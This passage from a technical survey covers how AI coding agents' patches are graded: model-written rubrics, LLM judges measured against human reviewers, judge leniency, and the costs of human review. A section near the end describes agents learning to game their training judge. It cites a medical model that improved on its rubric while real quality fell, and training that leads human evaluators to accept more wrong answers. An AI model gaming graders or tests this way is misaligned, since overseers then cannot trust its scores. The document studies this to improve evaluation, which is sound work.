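The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes criteria on four axes: which files the patch changes, whether it does what the issue asks, whether it avoids tricks such as weakening tests, and whether it seems likely to run correctly. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads each patch and marks each criterion as met or not, without running any code.

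The rubrics were meant to pick the best of 16 attempts at the same issue in SWE-bench Verified. Among Qwen3-Coder's patches, a random choice passed the benchmark's tests 39.6% of the time, and the patch with the highest rubric score passed 54.2% of the time. A perfect choice would have reached 65.6%, so the rubrics achieved a little over half of the possible improvement. Choosing with model-written tests reached 49.0%, and choosing with a judge that had no rubric reached 50.2%. Exploring the repository added 1.4 points with Qwen3-Coder's patches and 4.0 points with patches from a weaker model.

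Some patches pass the tests but fail the rubric. In one case, Matplotlib, a Python library for charts, crashed when someone saved a figure with a small inset chart and tight margins. The agent's patch avoided the crash by treating the inset as a box of zero size. The tests passed, but the saved figure's layout no longer accounted for the inset. The patch failed the rubric, which required the inset to keep its position and size.

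The same rubric also required the patch to set the variable `self.figure`. Setting it is one way to fix the crash, but a correct patch could instead obtain the missing object directly, and it would lose points for doing so.

In a sample of 100 tasks, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 classify cases where a patch passed the tests but failed a rubric criterion. It rated 54% of these failures useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. It rated the other 46% of little use, often because the criterion was redundant or too specific. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so a human expert might classify the failures differently.

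Gerek and colleagues adapted the method to measure patches instead of choosing between them. They told the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write only criteria that any correct solution could meet, and gave additional artifacts such as tests the lowest weight. The number of criteria depends on L, the number of changed lines in the golden patch:

N = min(60, round(8 + L/12))

The median golden patch in SWE-bench Verified changes seven lines, which gives nine criteria. A patch that changes 500 lines would give 50. The model is told only how many lines the golden patch changes. The judge, GPT-5.4, gets the criteria without their weights, so it can't be stricter on the important ones.

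Gerek and colleagues compared the scores with test results for 7,291 patches from fifteen systems. For a randomly chosen pair of one passing and one failing patch from the same task, the passing patch scores higher 82.6% of the time, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%. Results varied a lot between tasks. The rubric ranked every passing patch above every failing one on 27% of tasks, and did no better than chance on 9%.

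Rubric scores disagreed with test results often enough to matter. Among failing patches, 17.9% scored at least as high as the average passing patch, and 7.8% of passing patches scored no higher than the average failing one. The tests are sometimes wrong, so not every disagreement is a rubric error.

Golden patches lost the most points on the axis for changed files, where they averaged 0.75 out of 1, compared with 0.82 to 0.88 on the other three axes. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues also found that this axis was the most likely to be stricter than the human solution. This suggests that models tend to prescribe where a fix belongs even when told not to.

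Most of the random variation in scores comes from writing the rubric. When GPT-5.4 marked a patch repeatedly against the same rubric, the score had a standard deviation of about 0.02. Across three independently written rubrics for the same task, the standard deviation was about 0.08. FrontierCode and SWE Atlas do not report scores from two independent rubrics for one task, so it is unknown whether scores vary as much across experts' rubrics.

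The scores also become less useful as agents improve. On average, passing patches scored 0.48 higher than failing ones for the weakest of the fifteen systems, but only 0.06 higher for the strongest. A strong agent's failing patch usually looks sensible and meets most requirements, so a judge that can't run the code is unlikely to notice what is wrong.

| | Who writes the criteria | How the authors check them | Does the grader run the patch? |
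|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode | a maintainer of the project | deliberate attacks, four trial solutions and review | yes |
| SWE Atlas | professional software engineers | an audit by three experts | yes |
| Agentic Rubrics | a model that explores the repository | comparison with tests and golden patches | no |
| Repository-grounded rubrics | a model that explores the repository | comparison with tests and golden patches, and repeated rubric writing | no |

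Model-written rubrics are a reasonable way to rank many patches for the same issue, particularly when no tests exist. They are less suitable for deciding whether a single patch should be merged, which would at least require an expert to remove unnecessary criteria and a program to run the code.

### Defects that nobody foresaw

A rubric covers only what its author anticipated, whereas a maintainer who reads a patch can object to anything in it. Some of the faults in real agent patches would have been hard to anticipate.

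The Copilot patch that moved slow loading to the first `INIT` command is one example. Someone writing a rubric for that task might have required the module to load in under 50 milliseconds. With the patch, it loaded in 13 and would have passed. The maintainer saw that every session would still do the slow work, but would probably have thought of this problem only after seeing where the agent had moved that work.

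A general criterion, such as "the patch reuses existing code where it can", covers more possibilities. But applying it to Copilot's 14-method service for GitButler would require knowing that the project's query system could already store the data. The judge in Gerek and colleagues' method receives only the issue, the changes and the criteria. Giving it access to the repository would help, but would make each verdict slower and probably less predictable.

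The rubric can also penalize an unusually good patch. If an agent finds a simpler design than the author had in mind, its patch may break a limit on the files it can change. A maintainer who read the patch could reconsider the limit, but a program would apply it anyway. The trial solutions reduce this risk only for alternatives that the author or Devin comes up with.

Maintainers also miss problems when they do see the patch. They had merged the code in which Cognition's audit later found a vulnerability. When someone discovers a new kind of fault, an evaluator using a machine-applied rubric can add a criterion and regrade every stored patch, whereas human reviewers would have to read them all again. The new scores are comparable with each other, but not with those already published.

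Unforeseen defects probably matter more if developers train agents on similar rubrics. The medical model trained on a weighted rubric improved on that rubric's criteria but became much worse on the physicians' separate ones. A coding agent could likewise learn to satisfy the usual criteria on tests, scope and style, and its remaining faults would be ones those criteria don't cover. Its rubric scores would rise even if maintainers were no more willing to merge its patches.

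## Checking machine graders against human reviewers

An LLM judge can grade a patch wrongly because its rubric has the wrong criteria or because it applies a good rubric badly. An evaluator finds out how often this happens by having people review some of the same patches and comparing their verdicts with the judge's.

### How to run the comparison

The patches used to check the judge should come from the agents it will grade, and they should be ones that were not used to write the rubric or adjust the judge's instructions. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) shows how to do this for a simpler task. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled about 4,700 pairs of pull requests according to whether the second directly fixed the first. A researcher then labelled 100 newly drawn pairs instead of relying on the 50 that people had labelled earlier. For agents' pull requests, kappa between the model and the researcher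 was 0.78.

At least two people should review each patch, without seeing the machine grader's verdict or each other's. They mark every criterion and then decide whether they would merge the patch. Comparing their marks with the grader's shows which criteria it applies incorrectly. If a reviewer agrees with the grader on every criterion but would still reject the patch, the rubric is missing something.

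The evaluator counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, because a judge that rejects everything can still have high overall agreement with human reviewers if most patches are bad. The sample needs enough good and bad patches to estimate both error rates. If a judge wrongly accepts three of 30 bad patches, the 95% Wilson interval for its rate of wrong acceptance runs from 3% to 26%.

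Agreement between the reviewers shows how well a judge could reasonably do. The fairest comparison is between the judge's agreement with each reviewer and the reviewers' agreement with each other. Measuring the judge, but not the individual reviewers, against a consensus gives the judge an advantage, because discussion removes some of the reviewers' individual mistakes.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, warn against rechecking only the patches on which the judge and the reviewers disagree, because any correction would then favour the judge. They rechecked all 90 of their labels, which came from tests, and changed 11, eight from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong.

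### A test on 115 patches at Google

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, began by measuring how well people agree. Three of the researchers judged 52 patches for five bugs, each using a rubric they had written themselves. Kappa among the three was only 0.31. When each rater judged the patches again with a colleague's rubric, kappa between their first and second verdicts was 0.35 to 0.49. When two raters used the same rubric, kappa between them was 0.53 to 0.84.

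Much of the disagreement therefore came from the rubrics. Three new raters who shared a set of improved rubrics reached an agreement of 0.66. The students in Messer and colleagues' study disagreed despite sharing a rubric, but their rubric was general and covered the whole assignment, while each of the improved rubrics stated what a fix for one bug had to do.

The main study used 50 bugs found by sanitizers, programs that check running code for faults such as two threads changing the same data at once. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read each bug report and the human fix, then drafted a rubric with the cause of the bug, the requirements for a fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. In one bug, the code read a variable before giving it a value. The fix had to set the variable to the value that means "unset" in the class definition, and could not work around the problem in the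 test.

One developer corrected each draft rubric and a second checked the corrections. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts, although half of the drafts changed by no more than 14% of their length. They deleted material from 39 drafts and added material to only three. In 31 they removed needless requirements, such as "changes must be minimal". In ten they loosened requirements that only a near-copy of the human fix could meet, and in nine they corrected errors such as a wrong explanation of the bug.

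Google's repair agent had produced 20 patches for each bug. Shi and colleagues sampled up to three per bug that made the failing test pass, which gave them 115 patches for 48 bugs. Three raters judged each patch independently with the corrected rubric. They agreed unanimously on 81 and discussed the other 34 until they reached consensus. They judged 44 patches valid and 71 invalid, even though all 115 had passed the test.

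Gemini then judged the same patches with the same rubrics. It disagreed with the consensus on 25 of them, wrongly accepting 22 and wrongly rejecting three. Fourteen of the wrong acceptances were patches that the raters had also disputed. The figures for disputed patches in this table follow from the published results:

| | All 115 patches | 81 unanimous | 34 disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid patches accepted | 22 of 71 (31%) | 8 of 46 (17%) | 14 of 25 (56%) |
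| Valid patches rejected | 3 of 44 (7%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| Verdicts that match the consensus | 90 | 71 | 19 |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

The abstract leads with the kappa of 0.75, which covers only the unanimous patches. That figure overstates how well the judge would perform in actual use because it leaves out the patches that are hardest to judge. Nobody knows beforehand which patches people would dispute, so the judge has to grade them all. The problem grows if better agents produce more borderline patches. If half the patches were disputed and the error rates for disputed and unanimous patches stayed the same, the judge would be wrong on 28% of all patches instead of 22%.

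On the other hand, a disputed patch may have no clearly right answer, and individual raters also did badly on these patches. Each dispute was a two-to-one split, so at least a third of the raters' own verdicts on disputed patches differed from the final consensus, compared with 44% of the judge's. Across all patches, the figures were at least 10% for the raters and 22% for the judge. The raters had an advantage because they helped form the consensus, but the judge was probably still less reliable than a single rater.

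Ten of the judge's 25 errors came from overlooking a requirement, and six from an ambiguous rubric. The other nine concerned unnecessary changes, which the raters also disputed on nine patches. The developers may have contributed to this problem by deleting requirements for minimal changes. Shi and colleagues propose a general rule that unnecessary changes make a patch invalid. This would make verdicts more consistent but could also disqualify patches with small clean-ups that many maintainers accept.

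The human corrections seem to matter a great deal. With the uncorrected drafts, kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.38, and the judge rejected about a third of the valid patches instead of 7%. When the judge had the human fix but no rubric, kappa was 0.39. But part of the improvement came from the study's design, since the raters had used the corrected rubrics too. The study shows that a machine can apply these rubrics moderately well, but because members of the research team wrote the corrections and rated the patches, it doesn't show whether the developers who own the code would agree with the rubrics.

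### Agreement on individual criteria

Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026), in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, used 18 LLM judges, each of which counted the problems of one kind in a patch. Two researchers with more than eight years of Java experience counted the same problems in 100 patches. The correlations between the judges' counts and the average of the researchers' counts ranged from 0.395 to 0.684. These are some of the highest and lowest:

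| Quality | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Formatting | 0.684 |
| Readable and up-to-date comments | 0.675 |
| Clear names | 0.654 |
| Tests that cover the change | 0.634 |
| Duplicate or redundant code | 0.401 |
| Room for future changes | 0.398 |
| Correct behaviour | 0.395 |

With 100 patches, the 95% interval is roughly 0.22 to 0.55 for correct behaviour and 0.56 to 0.78 for formatting. The difference between the two is therefore probably real, but the order of the qualities that scored between them is uncertain. The judges did best on formatting, which a linter can check more reliably, and worst on correct behaviour, which tests can partly check. They may be most useful for comments and names, which no program checks well.

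A high correlation doesn't rule out leniency, because a judge that always found half as many problems as the researchers would still have a correlation of 1. To interpret the lower correlations, an evaluator would also need to know how closely the two researchers' counts agreed, since they may have found redundant code hard to count too.

*DoGBench*, the benchmark for documentation patches, checks the rubric and the judge separately. Its developers first tried two other methods. In one, a model wrote questions from the original pull request and an agent tried to answer them from the new documentation, but the questions were often too broad or too technical. The other turned documentation into executable tests. This worked well for step-by-step instructions, but a test could fail because of unchanged documentation, a problem with the environment, or an assumption in the test itself.

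They settled on rubrics that language models write after researching the repository. To check these, project maintainers commented on anonymous patches, a model turned their comments into criteria, and the maintainers edited and approved each criterion. They did this without seeing the generated rubrics. The two sets overlapped as follows:

| | Found in the other set | Missing from it | In conflict with it |
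|---|---|---|---|
| 242 maintainers' criteria | 220 (91%) | 17 | 5 |
| 361 generated criteria | 216 (60%) | 137 | 8 |

The generated rubrics cover most of what the maintainers wanted and add 137 criteria. Of these, 76 were routine checks that reviewers often leave unstated, such as a ban on invented commands. The other 61 could make the rubric stricter than a maintainer would be. Even so, when the developers scored the same patches with both sets of criteria, 85% of the pairs of patches for the same task came out in the same order.

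In a separate check of the judge, a human reviewer and two models marked 20 patches against 330 generated criteria. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the human reference on 93.9% of the criteria and Claude Sonnet 5 on 91.2%. These figures may be too high, because one of the paper's authors settled disagreements in the human reference after the review. DoGBench's developers acknowledge that the figures do not measure blind agreement between two people.

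An error rate of 6% per criterion accumulates across a patch's criteria. GPT-5.6 Terra's 20 disagreements average one per patch. DoGBench has about four blockers per patch. If the judge is also wrong on 6% of those, and its errors are independent, about 22% of patches get at least one wrong verdict on a blocker (1 − 0.939⁴). Evaluators should therefore report agreement on the final verdict as well as on individual criteria.

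### No comparison with merge decisions

No preprint from 2026 appears to have tested an LLM judge against maintainers' merge decisions on the same patches. The closest is probably *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026), which uses information available at submission to predict whether a project will accept a pull request. The predictions are moderately accurate, and the study recommends using them to decide what to review first rather than to accept or reject changes. They come from statistical models and provide little evidence of how well an LLM judge reads code.

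Past merge decisions would be a poor standard anyway, because they depend on the contributor's connections as well as the workflow reasons that Peralta and colleagues found. Qi and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Tsay and colleagues of 659,501 pull requests, in which earlier contact with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did.

New decisions by maintainers who don't know who wrote the code would be a better standard for checking machine graders. METR collected 296 such decisions, with reasons, in a 2026 study. Running a machine grader on the same patches would show whether it rejects the ones the maintainers rejected, and for the same reasons.

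### Judges accept too many bad patches

Leniency is the best-documented fault of LLM judges for code. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, a single-author study, had three models judge patches from 35 agents for 250 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The judges saw only the issue and the patch. The standard was the benchmark's tests, which sometimes reject correct code, so not every apparent error is real. These are the medians across the agents:

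| Judge | Failing patches accepted (range) | Passing patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% (7.5% to 95.0%) | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% (9.5% to 90.0%) | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% (2.0% to 69.0%) | 22.2% |

Running a model grader at higher effort can reduce the number of wrong patches it accepts. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review 90 Django patches that had passed the original tests. Stronger tests and a recheck of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The models could read the repository and run code. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. For Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, the rate fell from 78% to 51%. Opus rejected only two of the 35 correct patches at any effort level. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Trust My Bot, a tool that uses AI models to review agents' code.

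These rates may overstate the problem. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not require what the stronger test checks, so accepting them could be reasonable. Without those 32, the sample was too small to confirm that high effort helps. Every time a model gave a verdict without any recorded thinking, it accepted the patch. This is a clear warning sign of a careless review, and an evaluator could rerun such reviews.

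Telling the judge to be careful is less reliable. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four AI reviewers how likely each patch was to fail. When the instructions said that a wrong acceptance was ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, the reviewers' estimates rose by 14 to 17 percentage points, although the patches and the evidence were the same. The resulting decisions were worse than rejecting every patch.

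They recommend asking only for the probability and letting a program apply the costs. If p is the probability that the patch is bad, accepting it has an expected cost of 10p and rejecting it costs 1 − p. The program should accept the patch only if

10p < 1 − p, and so p < 1/11, or about 9%

In the test, this method accepted no patches at a cost ratio of ten to one. This avoided the extra losses, but the method's probabilities weren't good enough to pick out any patch that was safe to accept.

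An evaluator can also choose a strict judge and measure how many good solutions it rejects. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested its judge on 292 human-labelled solutions before using it. The judge accepted none that people had rejected, but only 64.6% of the acceptable ones, so its success rates are best read as minimums. This judge had an easier task than most, because it could compare each solution with the developer's own. Even so, it accepted four of the five solutions that failed an automatic check of the code's structure, so evaluators should run such checks first.

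### Error rates change with the agent

A judge's errors can also distort comparisons between agents. In Li's study, all three judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents more often than failed patches from the weaker half on the same task, by 21 to 26 percentage points. A strong agent's mistakes are probably harder to see. Li found the same pattern with eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, on the same issues.

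A new version of an agent can therefore look better than it is. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved to a different setup with higher effort, the share of patches that passed the tests fell by a negligible 0.4 points, but GPT-5 mini's verdicts showed an improvement of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's showed one of 9.6.

Correcting for the judge's known error rates can make matters worse if the rates come from the old version. Suppose 60% of the patches from both versions are good. The judge accepts 80% of good patches from either version, but 40% of the old version's bad patches and 50% of the new version's. It accepts 64% of the old version's patches and 68% of the new one's, which suggests an improvement of four points that doesn't exist. The Rogan–Gladen formula with the old error rates gives the new version

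(0.68 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40) = 70%

The old version's corrected rate is 60%, so the false improvement has grown from four points to ten. In Li's data, reusing old error rates this way raised the average comparison error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Having people label new patches from both versions on the same tasks fixes this problem.

### Length, model family and missing context

Earlier research found that LLM judges prefer longer answers, but there is less evidence about patches. DoGBench reports that its judges may overlook wordy documentation. A general instruction to find text with little information flagged 3.2% of the patches, while an instruction that listed specific patterns, such as repeated explanations and excessive bullet points, flagged 7.6%. Only human labels could show which figure is more accurate. To test whether a judge favors longer patches, an evaluator could add redundant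 comments to 50 patches and count how many verdicts improve.

Evidence that judges favour their own model family is mixed. Li also tested judges on web-agent attempts that experts had labelled as successes or failures. One Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 percentage points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, while a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. Only three of the 14 comparisons within a family were statistically significant, so the preference may be small or absent. Using judges from two families and reporting their results separately is still a sensible precaution.

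Missing context is a more obvious handicap, because the judge may not notice that a patch duplicates existing code. An evaluator can give the judge access to the repository and can also have someone who knows the project put the necessary facts in the rubric. Access alone doesn't eliminate leniency, since Shen and colleagues' reviewers had it and still accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every setting. Their rates can't be compared directly with Li's, because all of their patches had already passed the original tests and were harder to catch. Measuring the value of context would require running the same judge on the same patches with and without access to the repository.

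A judge may also recall a project's official fix from its training data. In 107 of Opus's 270 reviews, its reasoning or stated reasons appeared to rely on such a memory. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches in those reviews, compared with 46% in the others. However, another copy of Opus decided which reviews relied on memory, and the difference could reflect how hard the patches were. Using private code or issues newer than the judge's training data would reduce the risk.

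### When agents learn to satisfy the judge

Once a judge's score is part of training, the agent may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The medical model trained on a weighted rubric did this. Li cites a more general 2023 result by Gao and colleagues. When they trained a model long enough against a fixed automatic grader, the grader's scores kept rising while true quality fell.

People can be misled in a similar way. In another study that Li cites, Wen and colleagues report that training a model on human feedback can make human evaluators accept more of its wrong answers. People who check a judge should therefore run the code and look for specific defects instead of relying on their impression of the patch.

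FrontierCode attacks the rubric beforehand, which removes the tricks people can think of. The developer also needs a check that training doesn't use, such as a second judge with different criteria and regular reviews by people, to catch tricks the agent discovers during training. If the training judge's acceptance rate climbs from 40% to 70% while reviewers' acceptance stays at 35%, the agent has mostly learned to satisfy the judge. Reviewers need new patches for each of these checks, because error rates measured before training may no longer apply.

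## What review costs and how to divide it between people and machines

Every new agent needs some human review, if only to check the machine grader, and the people who can do it are short of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of human reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

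The company's merged pull requests would be a weak golden baseline, because reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything. Reverts did not become more common, but He et al. point out that many defects and maintenance problems never lead to a revert.

A machine reviewer does not necessarily save people time. According to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests after their projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer.

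### Where the hours go

An evaluator pays some costs once, such as recruiting, and others for every patch. METR published neither its maintainers' hourly rates nor the review times it recorded.

Assuming each review takes 30 minutes, METR's 296 agent patches and 47 golden patches would take about 172 hours to review, or 43 hours for each of the four maintainers. Adding another model with 60 patches would take 30 more hours, as would getting second ratings for 60 patches. To save time, METR reviewed only half of the golden patches, which would have saved about 24 hours at this rate.

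Reviewers who don't maintain the project also have to learn its code. If that takes five hours, it adds 30 minutes per patch for someone who reviews ten patches and three minutes for someone who reviews 100. Collecting many patches from a few projects therefore takes less reviewer time per patch, but the results then apply to fewer kinds of software.

Repository records are a poor source for review times because they include waiting. At He and colleagues' company, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging, but it is unknown how much of that time reviewers spent reading. The number of review rounds is a better sign of extra work. Zhong and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, studied 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. An evaluator who lets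 agents revise their patches should allow time for the extra rounds.

### Writing a rubric once or reviewing every time

The FrontierCode rubrics that Lu and colleagues describe took more than 40 hours to write for each of 150 tasks, or at least 6,000 hours in total, not counting the staff reviews. Directly reviewing the 750 patches from one setting (one model at one level of reasoning effort) would take 375 hours at 30 minutes each. The rubrics therefore save time only after 6,000 / 375 = 16 settings, such as eight models at two levels of effort. At an assumed $100 an hour, writing the rubrics costs $600,000, while direct review costs $37,500 per setting.

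The result depends heavily on the review time:

| Time per patch | Where the figure comes from | Hours per setting | Settings to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 minutes | maintainers scoring solutions to their own issues (Kwa and colleagues) | 44 | 137 |
| 8 minutes | contractors scoring the same kind of work (Kwa and colleagues) | 100 | 60 |
| 30 minutes | assumption | 375 | 16 |
| 1 hour | slightly less than an expert comparison in GDPval | 750 | 8 |
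| 2 hours | engineers settling doubts about a benchmark task (Dan and colleagues) | 1,500 | 4 |

The first two figures come from a handful of small issues, and the last two do not come from patch reviews. Thirty minutes seems reasonable for a moderate-sized patch, but a patch that changes 1,500 lines could easily take two hours.

The calculation also assumes that people trust the rubrics and that the rubrics stay current. If reviewers still check 100 patches from each new setting, they spend 50 hours on it, so the rubrics save 325 hours per setting instead of 375 and break even after 19 settings. If the tasks become too easy or the projects change their standards, someone has to write new rubrics. Cognition released a harder version of FrontierCode less than five months after the first.

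A cheaper option is to have a model draft the criteria and experts correct them. Liu and colleagues did this for their 43 enterprise tasks. One model pass extracted requirements from the product document without seeing any code, and another listed the changes in the reference patch without guessing their purpose. Comparing the two lists removed incidental edits, and further automated steps split the rest into separate criteria. Experts in the business joined only at the end, to check all 750 criteria for ambiguity, duplicates and gaps.

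If each check took ten minutes, the audit would need 125 hours, or about three hours per task. That is far less than 40 hours, but the ten minutes is an assumption, and the estimate leaves out the time engineers spent building the pipeline. An expert who corrects a draft may also overlook a requirement that is missing from it.

### Combining machine grades with human reviews

Nobody has to review 750 patches just to estimate what share of them maintainers would accept. A random sample of 100 gives an estimate with a standard error of at most five percentage points, if the patches are independent. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to improve such an estimate with machine grades, without assuming that the machine is accurate:

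estimate = judge's acceptance rate on the unreviewed patches + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the reviewed patches

A verdict is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The second term measures the judge's average error and corrects for it.

Suppose an LLM judge grades 1,100 patches and people review a random 100 of them. The judge accepts 60% of the other 1,000. The verdicts on the 100 reviewed patches are:

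| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People accept** | 41 | 4 | 45 |
| **People reject** | 21 | 34 | 55 |
| **Total** | 62 | 38 | 100 |

People accept 45% and the judge accepts 62%, so the average difference is −17 points. The estimate is 60% − 17 points = 43%.

Its standard error combines the uncertainty in the correction and in the judge's acceptance rate. If D is the share of patches on which the judge and the reviewers disagree, G is the average gap, a is the judge's acceptance rate, n is the number of reviewed patches and N is the number of unreviewed ones, then

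standard error = √( (D − G²) / n + a(1 − a) / N )

Here D is 0.25 and G is 0.17, so the standard error is √(0.00221 + 0.00024), or 5.0 points. The human reviews alone give √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100), which is also 5.0 points, so the thousand machine grades have added almost no precision. Using them without the correction would give a standard error of only 1.5 points, but the estimate of 60% would be badly wrong.

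A stronger judge does help. Suppose it disagrees with the reviewers on 10% of patches, its acceptance rate is 8 points higher than theirs on average, and it accepts 54% of the unreviewed patches. Subtracting the 8 points gives an estimate of 46%, with a standard error of 3.4 points. People working alone would need about 210 reviews to get the same standard error.

### Giving the judge less weight

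The simple formula gives the judge's grades full weight even if they are poor. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, that depends on how useful the grades are. Its estimate is λ times the combined estimate plus (1 − λ) times the human acceptance rate, so λ = 1 gives the simple formula and λ = 0 removes the judge's influence.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the best value:

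λ = covariance of the human and judge's verdicts / ((1 + n/N) × variance of the judge's verdicts)

For the weaker judge, the covariance is 0.41 − 0.45 × 0.62 = 0.131 and the variance is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236. That makes λ about 0.51 and the estimate 44%. The same calculation for the stronger judge gives a λ of 0.74.

| | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with reviewers | 25% | 10% |
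| Value of 100 reviews, simple formula | about 100 reviews | about 210 |
| Value of 100 reviews, best weight | about 137 | about 249 |
| Reviews needed for a standard error of 3 points, best weight | 208 | 113 |

People alone would need 275 reviews for a standard error of 3 points. With the best weight, adding the judge can't make the estimate less precise than human review alone, so even the weaker judge saves some work. In practice, the evaluator must estimate λ from the same 100 reviews, so a small study may gain slightly less. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) includes an R package for planning the number of human reviews.

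More machine grades would barely help. With an unlimited number, the value of each human review grows by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. This caps the value of the 100 reviews at 142 for the weaker judge and 293 for the stronger one. Gemini's verdicts on the 115 patches at Google give a cap of about 158, so a real judge with corrected rubrics was closer to the weaker example.

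Dorner and colleagues also prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can more than halve the number of human labels needed. Strong agents are therefore the hardest to evaluate with few human reviews. Suppose reviewers accept 90% of an agent's patches, and the judge accepts 80%, all of which the reviewers also accept. The judge and reviewers agree on 90% of patches, as in the stronger example, but 100 reviews combined with the judge's verdicts are now at most as informative as 180 reviews alone. The limit might not apply to a judge with a maintainer's rubric, since it has information that the agent didn't have.

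Experiments on other tasks support the same conclusion. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on exam questions and chatbot answers, savings of more than half were rare and occurred only when a leading model judged much weaker ones. *The RAT* (2026), on systems that search documents to answer questions, examined the effect of adding machine labels to 200 human-labelled examples. Its judge accepted so many failures that even large numbers of machine labels could not replace a modest amount of human labelling.

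Rubrics that take a long time to write are therefore harder to justify by the review time they save. If 100 reviews with the judge are as informative as 137 without it, the judge saves 37 reviews per setting, or about 18 hours. An evaluator would need more than 300 settings to recover the time spent writing the rubrics, or about 80 with the stronger judge. The break-even after 16 settings applies only to an evaluator who would otherwise review every patch. Rubrics still have other uses, such as showing which criteria an agent fails and providing feedback for training.

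### Which patches people should review

The correction works only if the reviewed patches are typical of the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume in their basic method that the reviewed and unreviewed patches come from the same distribution. An evaluator can ensure this by choosing the patches with a random number generator.

If people review only the patches that the judge rejects or marks as doubtful, they never learn how many bad ones get through. *The End of Code Review* (2026) nevertheless recommends a similar approach for everyday development, in which agents review each other's code and people step in only when an agent flags uncertainty or a change is too risky. It argues that human review of everything can't keep pace with agents and becomes a formality. The figures from He and colleagues' company give this argument some support.

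The bias can be large for measurement. Suppose the weaker judge grades 1,000 patches in the same proportions as in the table, so it accepts 620 and rejects 380. People review only the 380 rejected patches and find 40 good ones. Adding those raises the estimated share of good patches from 62% to 66%, although the true share is 45%. The reviewers made no mistakes, but they never saw the 210 bad patches the judge had accepted.

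Runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the formulas above would make results from repeated runs look too certain. If the correlation between runs is 0.5, five runs on each of 150 tasks carry about as much information as 250 independent patches (750 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)). For the human sample, reviewing one run from each of 100 different tasks is better than reviewing all five runs from 20 tasks.

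### A staged plan

For 750 patches from one setting, an evaluator could divide the work like this:

1. **Commands.** A program runs the tests, the linter and the patch's own tests on the old code. Suppose 300 patches fail and 450 pass. In Liu and colleagues' system, automatic checks of this kind can reject a patch on a criterion but never approve it, so anything they can't settle goes to the judge.
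2. **Judge.** An LLM judge grades the 450 remaining patches and cites the code behind each verdict, which makes its mistakes quicker to find. Liu and colleagues first collect the changed code and its connections to the rest of the program, so that the judge can see whether a new function is actually in use.
3. **Random sample.** People review 75 of the 450 patches that passed the commands and 25 of the 300 that failed, without seeing the machine's verdicts.
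4. **Contested cases.** People also review about 30 patches on which two judges disagree.

The sample includes some failed patches because tests sometimes reject good code. Each of the 75 patches stands for six others like it, while each of the 25 stands for 12, so the evaluator has to weight the results. If people accept 36 of the 75 (48%) and one of the 25 (4%), the estimated acceptance rate is

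0.6 × 48% + 0.4 × 4% = 30.4%

A simple count of 37 acceptances among 100 reviews would give 37%. The judge's grades can then make the 48% estimate more precise, using the combined formula on the 450 patches that passed the commands.

Reviews of contested patches are for correcting individual verdicts and finding unclear criteria. They should not normally count toward the acceptance rate, because these patches are harder than average. If people review every contested patch, however, the evaluator can include them as a third group, weighted by their share of all patches.

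The plan needs 150 reviews, including 20 in which a second reviewer rates the same patch to measure agreement. At 30 minutes each, these take 75 hours, compared with 375 hours for reviewing every patch once. After about 50 random reviews, the evaluator can estimate how often the judge and the reviewers disagree. If they disagree on a quarter of the patches, the remaining money is better spent on more human reviews than on more machine grades.
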